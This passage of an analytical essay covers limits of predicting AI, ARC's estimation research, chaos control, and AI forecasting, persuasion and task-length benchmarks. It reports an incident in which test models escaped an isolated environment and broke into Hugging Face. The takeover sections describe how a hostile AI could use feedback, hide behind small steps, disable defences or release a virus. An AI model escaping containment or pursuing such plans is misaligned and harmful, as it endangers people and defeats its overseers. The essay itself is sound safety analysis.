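In a wide network, each unit adds up many outputs from the layer before, and such sums nearly follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer by its units' average outputs and how those outputs vary together, and calculate the next layer's description from that. They also track higher *cumulants*, statistics that measure how the sums depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but reduces the error in a wide network.

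They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their best method takes time on the order of n/ε² to reach an average squared error of ε², where n is the number of units in each layer. Sampling takes time on the order of n²/ε². In experiments with 256 units per layer, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked the most terms.

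The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of an unusual event. They gave their method about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling with the same computation would have only about a 1% chance of finding such an event even once.

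So a network's average behaviour can be predicted with less computation than running it takes. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple formula, unlike any collection of real prompts. The method's guarantees don't extend to trained networks, and in practice the program is slower than its count of arithmetic operations suggests. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step to trained networks still to be done.

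In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the group's earlier work on rare outputs in other models, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a network's internals also beat naive sampling there, but that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler, random networks. ARC expects much more trouble with networks that apply the same weights repeatedly, because these can carry out any computation. A model that keeps rereading its own reasoning also applies its weights repeatedly, so irreducibility is most likely in the case that is hardest for ARC's method.

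### Do striking regularities have explanations?

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the cases it has checked are typical. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle* and extends it to any program that must stop within a million steps. Wu and colleagues call a broad version of the principle bold, because it would imply that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

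This is compatible with irreducibility. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. The algorithm can use the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but nothing explains the 49%, so it has to run the 1,024 cases, or as many as it has time for. ARC therefore accepts that part of a network's behavior may have no shortcut, and aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes to do far better on trained networks because it expects them to have a lot of structure.

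That hope rests on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about the trained network's structure explained it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that map each 3n-bit input to a different 3n-bit output. Of the inputs, 2^(2n) end in n zeros. If such a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We would expect about 2^n such cases, and the chance of having none would be about e^(−2^n), or roughly 1 in 10^445 for n = 10.

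Some circuits have no such cases for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this surprising property has a reason for it that can be written down briefly. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a short hint, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

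Nobody has proved ARC's conjecture. ARC allows the checker to be wrong about some circuits because a perfect checker would imply that NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet".

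Wolfram's search method helps explain why his rule arrays succeed, although they look like a counterexample because they seem to just happen to work. He made many random changes and kept the helpful ones, and a one-in-a-thousand result is no surprise after a few thousand attempts. ARC allows an explanation to include facts about how training selected the weights. For a rule array, most of the explanation might be that the search continued until the pattern lasted 50 steps. That would be enough for ARC's algorithm, but it wouldn't explain how the array works.

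### Averages, single answers and worst cases

Developers already predict some averages very well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used smaller training runs, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, to forecast the model's final error at predicting text. The regular curves that Wolfram mentions make such forecasts possible. But a model's average error doesn't show whether it will write a working bomb recipe for one user in a million.

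A developer can find out how a chatbot will answer a single question by running it and reading the output. Irreducibility doesn't matter much in this case, because the run takes little computation and the answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent is different, since its next action depends on how the world responds to its last one, and the run itself may do damage.

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every input that anyone could give the model. Formal verification is meant to provide such a guarantee, but it is infeasible for large language models. Safety doesn't always require one. If users would meet a fault only by accident, it is enough to know that its probability under normal use is tiny. If attackers are looking for the fault, that probability is a poor measure of the risk, because they will choose the inputs that trigger it.

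The probability of a rare fault is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the fault occurs and 0 otherwise, so ARC's work on averages could help with catastrophes. Sampling is a poor way to measure such an average. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that a fault with probability p may take on the order of 1/p samples to measure, and that results for one collection of inputs may not hold for another.

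To deal with attackers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe while training the model to behave well on them. The advantage, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is that developers wouldn't need a single example of the model behaving catastrophically, because they could infer the risk from the learned algorithm. So far nobody can do this for a commercial model, so developers still assess the most important risks by running the model and observing its behavior.

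### What testing caught and missed in 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how running a model and watching what it does can go wrong. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally.

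CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments.

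Irreducibility is therefore a poor excuse for what happened. Nobody could have worked out which flaw the models would exploit next without doing much of the same work as the models. But it was possible, and useful, to predict without that detail that the models would break out when they got the chance. OpenAI had already detected this behaviour in earlier runs and failed to respond in time.

The July incident, in which the test itself caused the harm, does show a weakness in relying on tests instead of prediction. If the only way to learn what an agent will do is to run it, the test environment has to contain whatever the agent turns out to be capable of.

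OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment, and it is about detecting an attack, not predicting one. The claim suggests that testing a model without safeguards can make it look more dangerous than the released product. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because after release it may face situations that no tester thought of. OpenAI's plans include stronger isolation for its research systems, monitoring the models' written reasoning, and more auditing of their alignment.

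Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably safe" is a lower standard than the guarantee Wolfram rules out, and the argument can rest on measured failure rates and barriers as well as proofs. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a safety case that began with deployment would have come too late. It would also have had to cover training and testing, when developers know least about what the models will do.

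## Does control require prediction?

A cyclist can't predict which way the front wheel will point in thirty seconds, but stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. If other kinds of control work like this, limits on prediction matter less to both sides of the debate. People might keep an AI in check, or an AI might take over, without foreseeing what the other will do.

Rule 30 shows that control can require very little prediction. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting its centre column, but recolouring a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. A controller that may recolour the centre cell's left neighbour before each step can therefore keep the centre column black for ever, which no finite starting pattern can do unaided. It only has to check three cells at each step and recolour one when necessary. It looks one step ahead without predicting the rest of the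 pattern, and it controls only that column.

### The pinball argument and its critics

Heninger argued that no player can plan to do consistently well at pinball because nobody can predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces. A commenter on LessWrong gave the most detailed reply, arguing that this doesn't follow. Heninger's calculation doesn't include a player, and he could have drawn the same conclusion if the limit had been 13 bounces or 1,200. A skilled player steers the ball away from the regions where nearby paths separate, which doesn't require a long forecast or an infinitely precise measurement.

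Heninger's own figures show that a player could control the ball by intervening before each bounce. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre each time, and a magnet then corrects its path. If a bounce multiplies the remaining error by five, the ball is about half a millimetre off when the magnet corrects it again. The error doesn't build up, so the hundredth bounce is no harder to control than the first, even though the camera's margin of error is a million times an atom's width.

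The commenter added that speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple control systems can contain it because they react quickly. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors without a theory of how people choose, because it detects the shape the person's hand is forming and responds within the same throw.

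Some unstable systems can be stabilised without even measuring them. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For an ideal 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm either side of centre, about 23 vibrations a second are enough.

Some chaotic systems, but not all, have regions where they are very insensitive to small changes, and a controller can keep them there. The commenter argued that any system that is very sensitive in some places must have such regions. But in the logistic map with the formula sin²(2^n θ), an error in the angle doubles at every step, wherever the system is, so a controller has to keep making corrections.

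Another reader thought the lesson of pinball was to avoid unstable processes rather than control them. The commenter replied that control usually means avoiding them. He also listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as paying a professional, opening the back of the machine or gluing false numbers over the display. Chaos doesn't prevent any of these. An AI pursuing a real-world result could likewise look for methods that nobody had considered part of the problem.

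A separate LessWrong post argued that the case from chaos proves too much. If planning requires prediction, and chaos is common and unpredictable, then people shouldn't be able to achieve much either, yet they have built cities and cured diseases. Defenders could reply that people have already found most of the predictable features of the world and left only chaos for an AI. But they would have to show this without also ruling out further human progress, and they would have to show that an AI couldn't avoid or alter the chaotic parts.

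That refutes the claim that chaos makes a dominant AI impossible, but not Heninger's weaker claim that some abilities have a low ceiling. The post also doesn't show how much an AI could gain from the features that remain predictable, since the lack of a known limit isn't evidence of a large advantage.

Heninger had accepted part of the critics' case before they made it. In its list of arguments affected by chaos, AI Impacts says an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board. It also says people could partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjusted the inputs daily as the uncertainties grew. The two sides therefore agree about much of the physics but disagree about whether limits on forecasting imply much about limits on skill. The critics are right that they imply little.

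### Holding a chaotic system still

Physicists have a method for controlling chaos with small corrections, which Ott, Grebogi and Yorke described in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits*, which are repeating patterns that the system would follow for ever if it started exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. The method is to choose a useful orbit, wait until the system comes close to it, and then make a small adjustment at each step to push the system back towards it.

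The logistic map is a good example. Each new value is r·x(1 − x), where x is the current value and r is normally 3.9. The controller can raise or lower r by up to 0.05, or about 1.3%. The simplest orbit is a single value that reproduces itself, x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436. If x is a small distance d above this target, the next value is about 1.9d below it, so the error nearly doubles and changes sign. Raising r by s increases the next value by about 0.19s. The controller can therefore cancel the error by measuring d and changing r by about 10d.

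Starting 0.005 above the target, the results are:

| Step | Distance from target, no control | Distance from target, with control | Change made to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.0096 | −0.0002 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.0000004 | −0.000004 |
| 7 | −0.48 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Without control, x has fallen to about 0.26 by the seventh step. The control adjustments soon become tiny, because a system close to its target needs almost no correction.

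The controller can act only when x is within 0.005 of the target, because correcting a larger error would take a larger change to r than is permitted. If x spent about equal time in every part of its range, it would come that close roughly once in 90 steps. Halving the permitted change would double the wait.

The controller still works when its measurements are slightly wrong. If each measurement is off by up to 0.001, the correction is slightly off too, and the next value of x ends up as much as 0.0019 from the target. The controller then measures again, so the error never builds up. It can hold x near 0.7436 for a million steps, even though a forecast based on one such measurement would be useless within about a dozen.

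Delay is more damaging. If the measurements arrive two steps late, the controller has to estimate the present value from an old one, and the error of 0.001 has grown to about 0.0036 by the time it acts. The next value can then be 0.0069 from the target, which is too far for the permitted adjustment to correct. Control therefore requires some prediction. The controller has to predict how the system will respond to an adjustment and what it will do during the delay between measurement and adjustment.

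Engineers can sometimes cope with a delay by planning ahead. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method to systems that change as fast as the controller can act, or faster. This version calculates each adjustment one or more cycles before it is due, which gives the controller more time to act but requires a longer forecast.

Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen orbit most of the time but occasionally wandered off before the controller brought it back. This happened less often when there was less noise. The method works without the system's equations, because the orbit and the effect of an adjustment can be estimated from past measurements. Experimenters soon used it on a physical system and switched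 between two orbits at will.

Ott and colleagues even regarded chaos as an advantage, because a small adjustment to a chaotic system can select any of many different orbits, whereas in a regular system it changes the behaviour only slightly. They speculated that brains might need chaos for this flexibility. The rabbit experiment that AI Impacts describes fits the idea, since the neurons' rhythm after a familiar smell seems to be one of the unstable orbits within their normal chaos.

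### When feedback works

The logistic map is easy to control because the controller can see every error quickly, a failure only means another wait, and the map has no preference about where it ends up. Feedback becomes unreliable when any of these advantages is missing.

Suppose an opponent can also change r after seeing what the controller has done. If the opponent can change it by 0.01, the next value ends up at most about 0.002 from the target, and the controller can correct that. If the opponent can change r by 0.05, as much as the controller can, it can push x about 0.0095 from the target, and the controller loses control in a single step. The most the opponent can be allowed to change r is 0.05/1.9, or about 0.026. Because this system magnifies errors by 1.9 at each step, the controller has to be about 1.9 times as strong as its opponent, and it would have to be five times as strong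 in a system that magnified them by five.

An opponent that can tamper with the measurements needs hardly any strength. If the controller always reads 0.7436, it makes no corrections, and the chaotic system moves away from that value on its own.

Control still requires long-range forecasts when a step can't be undone. A gardener who is unsure how much water a plant needs can give it a little and check again the next day. But a government deciding whether to release a new species into the wild may be unable to remove it afterwards, so it has to judge the long-term effects in advance. One LessWrong writer similarly argues that a superintelligence would have to work out how a new technology might change the world, and even the superintelligence's own learning and values, before deploying it.

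### People supervising an AI

Feedback is the best answer to the worry that nobody can predict an AI in detail. If supervisors see each mistake in time and can correct it, they don't need a guarantee that the AI will never do anything unexpected, which Wolfram argues is impossible.

People can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent is harder to supervise. If it takes one action a second and a supervisor checks its work once an hour, it takes 3,600 actions between checks. Developers can shorten this gap by making the agent ask permission before risky actions, or by using automatic monitors that are as fast as the agent. Waiting for permission slows the agent, and the monitors have to be reliable.

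Detecting an error helps only if someone responds to it. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was the slow part of the feedback loop because it had early warnings and didn't act on them in time.

It is disputed whether people will still recognise errors as AIs improve. A programmer can tell when a program crashes but may not notice a subtle security flaw. A government that takes an AI's economic advice might not learn for years that the advice was bad. Wolfram's remedy is experience, which helps less as AIs take on work that their supervisors could not do themselves.

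Many errors are reversible. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and withdraw a model that gives bad advice. It can't recall a dangerous recipe that thousands of people have copied, or bring back people whom an AI has killed. Dependence on an AI can make a reversible decision permanent. An operator can switch off an AI that has run a power station for a week, but after ten years there may be nobody left who knows how to run the station without it.

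The sharpest disagreement is about whether the AI would work against its supervisors. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to resist correction, while Zenil's group doubts that AIs would want to take over. If Yudkowsky is right, supervisors would be trying to control an opponent that had some influence over what they measure, since much of what people know about an AI's intentions comes from its own words and behaviour. In that case, feedback couldn't replace alignment, because feedback depends on the AI not trying to defeat it.

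### An AI pursuing a plan against resistance

An AI that wanted to take over could use feedback too. It wouldn't need a ten-year forecast if it could try something, watch how people responded and adjust. Elections, markets and armies usually change over hours or months, and a computer with access to the news and people's messages could react much faster.

AI Impacts agrees that an individual person might be controllable without being predictable, but says the controller would have to send the right kind of signal before errors grow. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, the controller would need to make atom-sized corrections inside the brain more than once a second. If the randomness averages out at a larger scale, such as whole neurons, influence from outside might be enough. AI Impacts doesn't know which is true throughout the brain, but thinks at least some parts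 would need corrections from inside, and concludes that nobody could control a brain completely.

People could also break the loop. One LessWrong commenter suggested that if an AI had to keep correcting someone's thoughts, a stay in the countryside would clear the person's mind of its influence. Another proposed that people could base some decisions on random numbers that the AI couldn't see or influence. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors with a hidden die loses only a third of the games in the long run, however clever the opponent. But the die doesn't help against the robot with the high-speed camera, which doesn't need to predict the throw. Random choices protect people only if the AI can't respond before those choices take effect.

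An AI can easily recover from some mistakes. If a fraudulent email fails, the AI can send another. But a failed attempt to seize power might be its last, although this is disputed and depends partly on whether it had already copied itself to computers nobody knew about. A patient AI might avoid this risk by taking only small, harmless-looking steps and delaying open conflict until it was almost sure to win.

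If people resist, as assumed here, the AI has an opponent wherever they notice what it is doing. The comparison with the logistic map suggests that even resistance weaker than the AI can ruin its control, at least in an unstable situation. The commenter who proposed random decisions also argued that people or machines with faster feedback can undo a smarter opponent's interference, unless the opponent disables them first. This gives people a reason to keep fast, simple defences, such as the ability to cut off a data centre's power, but it also gives a hostile AI a reason to attack those defences early.

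But an AI doesn't need to steer people along a particular course if any outcome that leaves it in charge is good enough. A plan that needed millions of people to behave in a certain way would require constant correction, like balancing a pencil on its point. Releasing a virus would be more like knocking the pencil over, which takes one push, and the victims might react too late to stop it. Resistance and chaos are therefore better protection against an AI that is trying to govern people than against one that is only trying to get rid of them.

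### Is the future like chaos or like a gas?

The value of small corrections also depends on how long their effects last. In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, describes two attitudes that he thinks lie behind many arguments about AI.

On the first view, the effects of advanced AI behave like a chaotic system. Small differences in what people do during a short period now will decide whether intelligent life flourishes or everything of value is lost.

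On the second view, the effects are like those described by *statistical mechanics*, the physics of large numbers of particles. Nobody can follow each molecule in a balloon, but the pressure is steady because the individual motions average out. Similarly, people would develop many AIs gradually, and the sudden jumps would largely cancel out. The worst catastrophes would be unlikely, and things would probably go well if enough scientists took safety seriously. No single effort today would make much difference to the distant future, so people should work mainly on nearer problems.

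Achiam describes his position as about 10% the first view and 90% the second. He still thinks people could easily make decisions about AI that do great harm or permanently prevent much of what they could have achieved. He also admits that those exhausting themselves to prevent a catastrophe may be right.

On the first view, the situation is more like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys than a chaotic system such as the weather. In a chaotic system, no period is decisive, because a small disturbance next year can change what follows as much as one today. With the ball, a light touch decides which way it rolls but no longer matters once it has reached the bottom of a valley. Feedback could keep the ball on the ridge or guide it into the better valley, but only while it was still near the top. People who hold this view therefore worry mainly about irreversibility and less about unpredictability.

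Like the case for an ecosystem of misaligned AIs, the second view depends on the parts being fairly independent. If 10,000 people each toss a coin, the share of heads will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. If they all copy the result of one toss, it will be either 0% or 100%. A flaw that many AIs shared would be like the single toss. The averages also have to settle at levels people can live with. A steady trend towards handing over more control could be highly predictable and still end badly.

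Achiam wants researchers to get better at determining which view describes the world. Past accidents are weak evidence, because both views allow for mistakes that people recover from before AI becomes powerful enough to do permanent damage. Better evidence would be how similar the failures of different AIs are, and how quickly people lose the ability to reverse a decision once they depend on an AI.

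## How much do better predictions and plans win in practice?

An AI that predicts and plans better than people could gain a great deal if the limits on both lie far above human performance, but little if people are already close to them. Irreducibility and chaos imply that there are limits, but not how far above human performance they are. Finding that out requires comparisons, and researchers have made useful ones in weather forecasting, forecasting of human affairs, persuasion and long software tasks.

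### Cheaper weather forecasts and longer ones

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the laws of physics to it in steps of a few minutes. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from nearly four decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes in steps of six hours. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues compared it with the leading European simulation on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, up to ten days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while the simulation needs a supercomputer.

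The comparison makes GraphCast look slightly better than it is. When a storm's position is uncertain, a model can lower its average error by predicting a weaker storm over a wider area, and learned models tend to blur their forecasts in this way. GraphCast also depends on physical simulations, which helped produce its training data and the starting states for its forecasts. But it does show that a ten-day forecast can be made with far less computation than simulating the atmosphere minute by minute. Machine learning can therefore exploit a large pocket of reducibility in the atmosphere, one of Wolfram's favourite examples of an irreducible system.

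How far ahead we can predict depends on how accurately we know the starting state, so using less compute doesn't by itself extend the prediction horizon. Meteorologists have long put the horizon for weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to test that limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*.

The researchers started with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment and used GraphCast to forecast the following days. They compared the forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of weather, then extended the period by three days and continued.

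For 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day, the adjusted starting states cut the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones were after five, and by a common standard they remained useful for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to choose each starting state. They searched for a state from which the simulated weather would follow what had actually happened. They say that nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find such starting states in real time.

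Some of the adjustments also made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so GraphCast's mistakes don't explain the whole difference, but the gap suggests that much of the improvement wouldn't carry over to the real atmosphere.

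The traditional argument for a two-week limit is that errors grow fastest at small scales, such as in individual storms, and then spread to whole weather systems. Vonich and Hakim think their results are easiest to explain if small-scale errors affect the large scale only weakly, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than meteorologists believed. But GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual storms, so a sceptic could answer that it leaves out the process that sets the limit.

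Even in GraphCast, small errors double about once a day. At that rate, forecasting ten days further ahead would require knowing the starting state about 1,000 times more accurately. Learned models already produce forecasts with much less computation, but the only evidence that anyone can forecast much further ahead is still a hindcast, a test on past weather.

### AI against professional forecasters

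Human affairs are a better test of what an AI could do with a plan, since an AI would have to anticipate people to gain power. In forecasting tournaments, entrants are scored on the probabilities they give for questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The AI entrants, known as bots, are usually commercial language models inside a program that directs their research. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked one such system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It started three helper AIs and read 16 websites within two minutes, and answered 7% after five.

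In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AIs could overtake its professional forecasters (Pros) by mid-2027. It has been comparing a team of Pros with a team of leading bots since 2024. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the Pros gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the result. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 70% and the event occurred, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

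| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The figures up to mid-2025 come from Metaculus, which found no clear trend in them. The gap nearly closed in the spring of 2026, when Metaculus set the ten best bots against ten Pros on 99 questions and the difference between the teams was too small to distinguish from luck. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. Even so, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

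An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026, finishing ahead of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the AI, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

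The newspaper reports the placings but not the scores, so its report doesn't show how large the lead was over the best person or the crowd's combined forecast. It adds that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than strict contests. A year earlier, he had written that AIs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AIs statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions.

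Live tournaments are more reliable than papers that test an AI on questions whose answers are already known, because those answers can leak into the AI's research. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects several early claims of parity partly for this reason.

#### Is parity a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. So far they are right, since the bots have roughly caught up with the Pros and haven't clearly passed them. But the bots would also have had to catch up first if they were on their way to a large lead, so the next few seasons will test the prediction much better than the last two did.

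These tournaments are also poor at detecting a small lead. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the Pros say 65%. A perfect forecaster who said 70% would beat them by an average of only about 0.6 points. The margin of error in the spring was 3.6 points, so a perfect forecaster might well have appeared to tie with Pros this good. But in a betting market, somebody who pays 65 cents for a contract that has a 70% chance of paying a dollar makes an average profit of nearly 8%.

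Some evidence from people suggests that skill can let forecasters predict much further ahead. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that the best forecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had tested only the ordinary forecasters might have put the limit far too low. The Pros may be nearer the limit, but nobody has measured how near, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. AIs haven't been good at forecasting for long enough to test them over years.

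Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner takes a certain action. Most tournament questions don't include such a condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AIs were still worse than the top human forecasters at conditional questions, and expected them to improve gradually. An AI that matches the Pros at forecasting Tesla's deliveries may therefore be worse at planning than its score suggests.

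AIs are already far ahead on price and speed. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, the company whose system Alexander tried, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government can buy only a few human forecasts before making a decision. An AI could make thousands, comparing each possible move with the alternatives, although it would then depend on conditional forecasts, which have been the hardest kind for AIs.

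### Persuading people

Persuasion is the other ability in which Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to stay near the human level, but the results are much less favourable to their prediction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI.

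The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat, and the AIs moved them another 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

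Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AIs still led by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to zero. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

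This fits the idea that people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be, but only if the persuader has to write at human speed. Sentence for sentence, the AI was no better than a champion debater. In practice nobody has to limit an AI to what a person can type, so readers can't rely on that limit for protection.

A fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

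Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and donating up to a pound to a children's charity is a mild test of that. The experiment did not test whether an AI could talk an engineer into handing over a password. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that people may do better face to face or with an audience that already trusts them.

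The AI's effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among those who answered again. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. This fading would matter for an AI that needed lasting public support, but not for one trying to sway an election next week or get someone to transfer money this afternoon. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question open.

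An AI's scale is harder for people to match than its skill. The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. An AI company with enough chips could hold that many in 15 minutes.

### How mistakes build up over a long task

A plan can fail even in a predictable world if the planner makes a mistake. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published the best-known measurements of how AIs handle longer tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AIs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put this at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the horizon for an 80% success rate at 15 minutes.

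A simple model comes close to that difference. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that an AI may have roughly the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each minute the task would take a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success would then halve with every 59 minutes of task length. It would be 80% for tasks of about 19 minutes (59 × ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and 99% only for tasks of less than a minute.

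Horizons have lengthened quickly since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, although METR later found that a problem in its method had inflated recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Reliability has also improved. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling about every four months.

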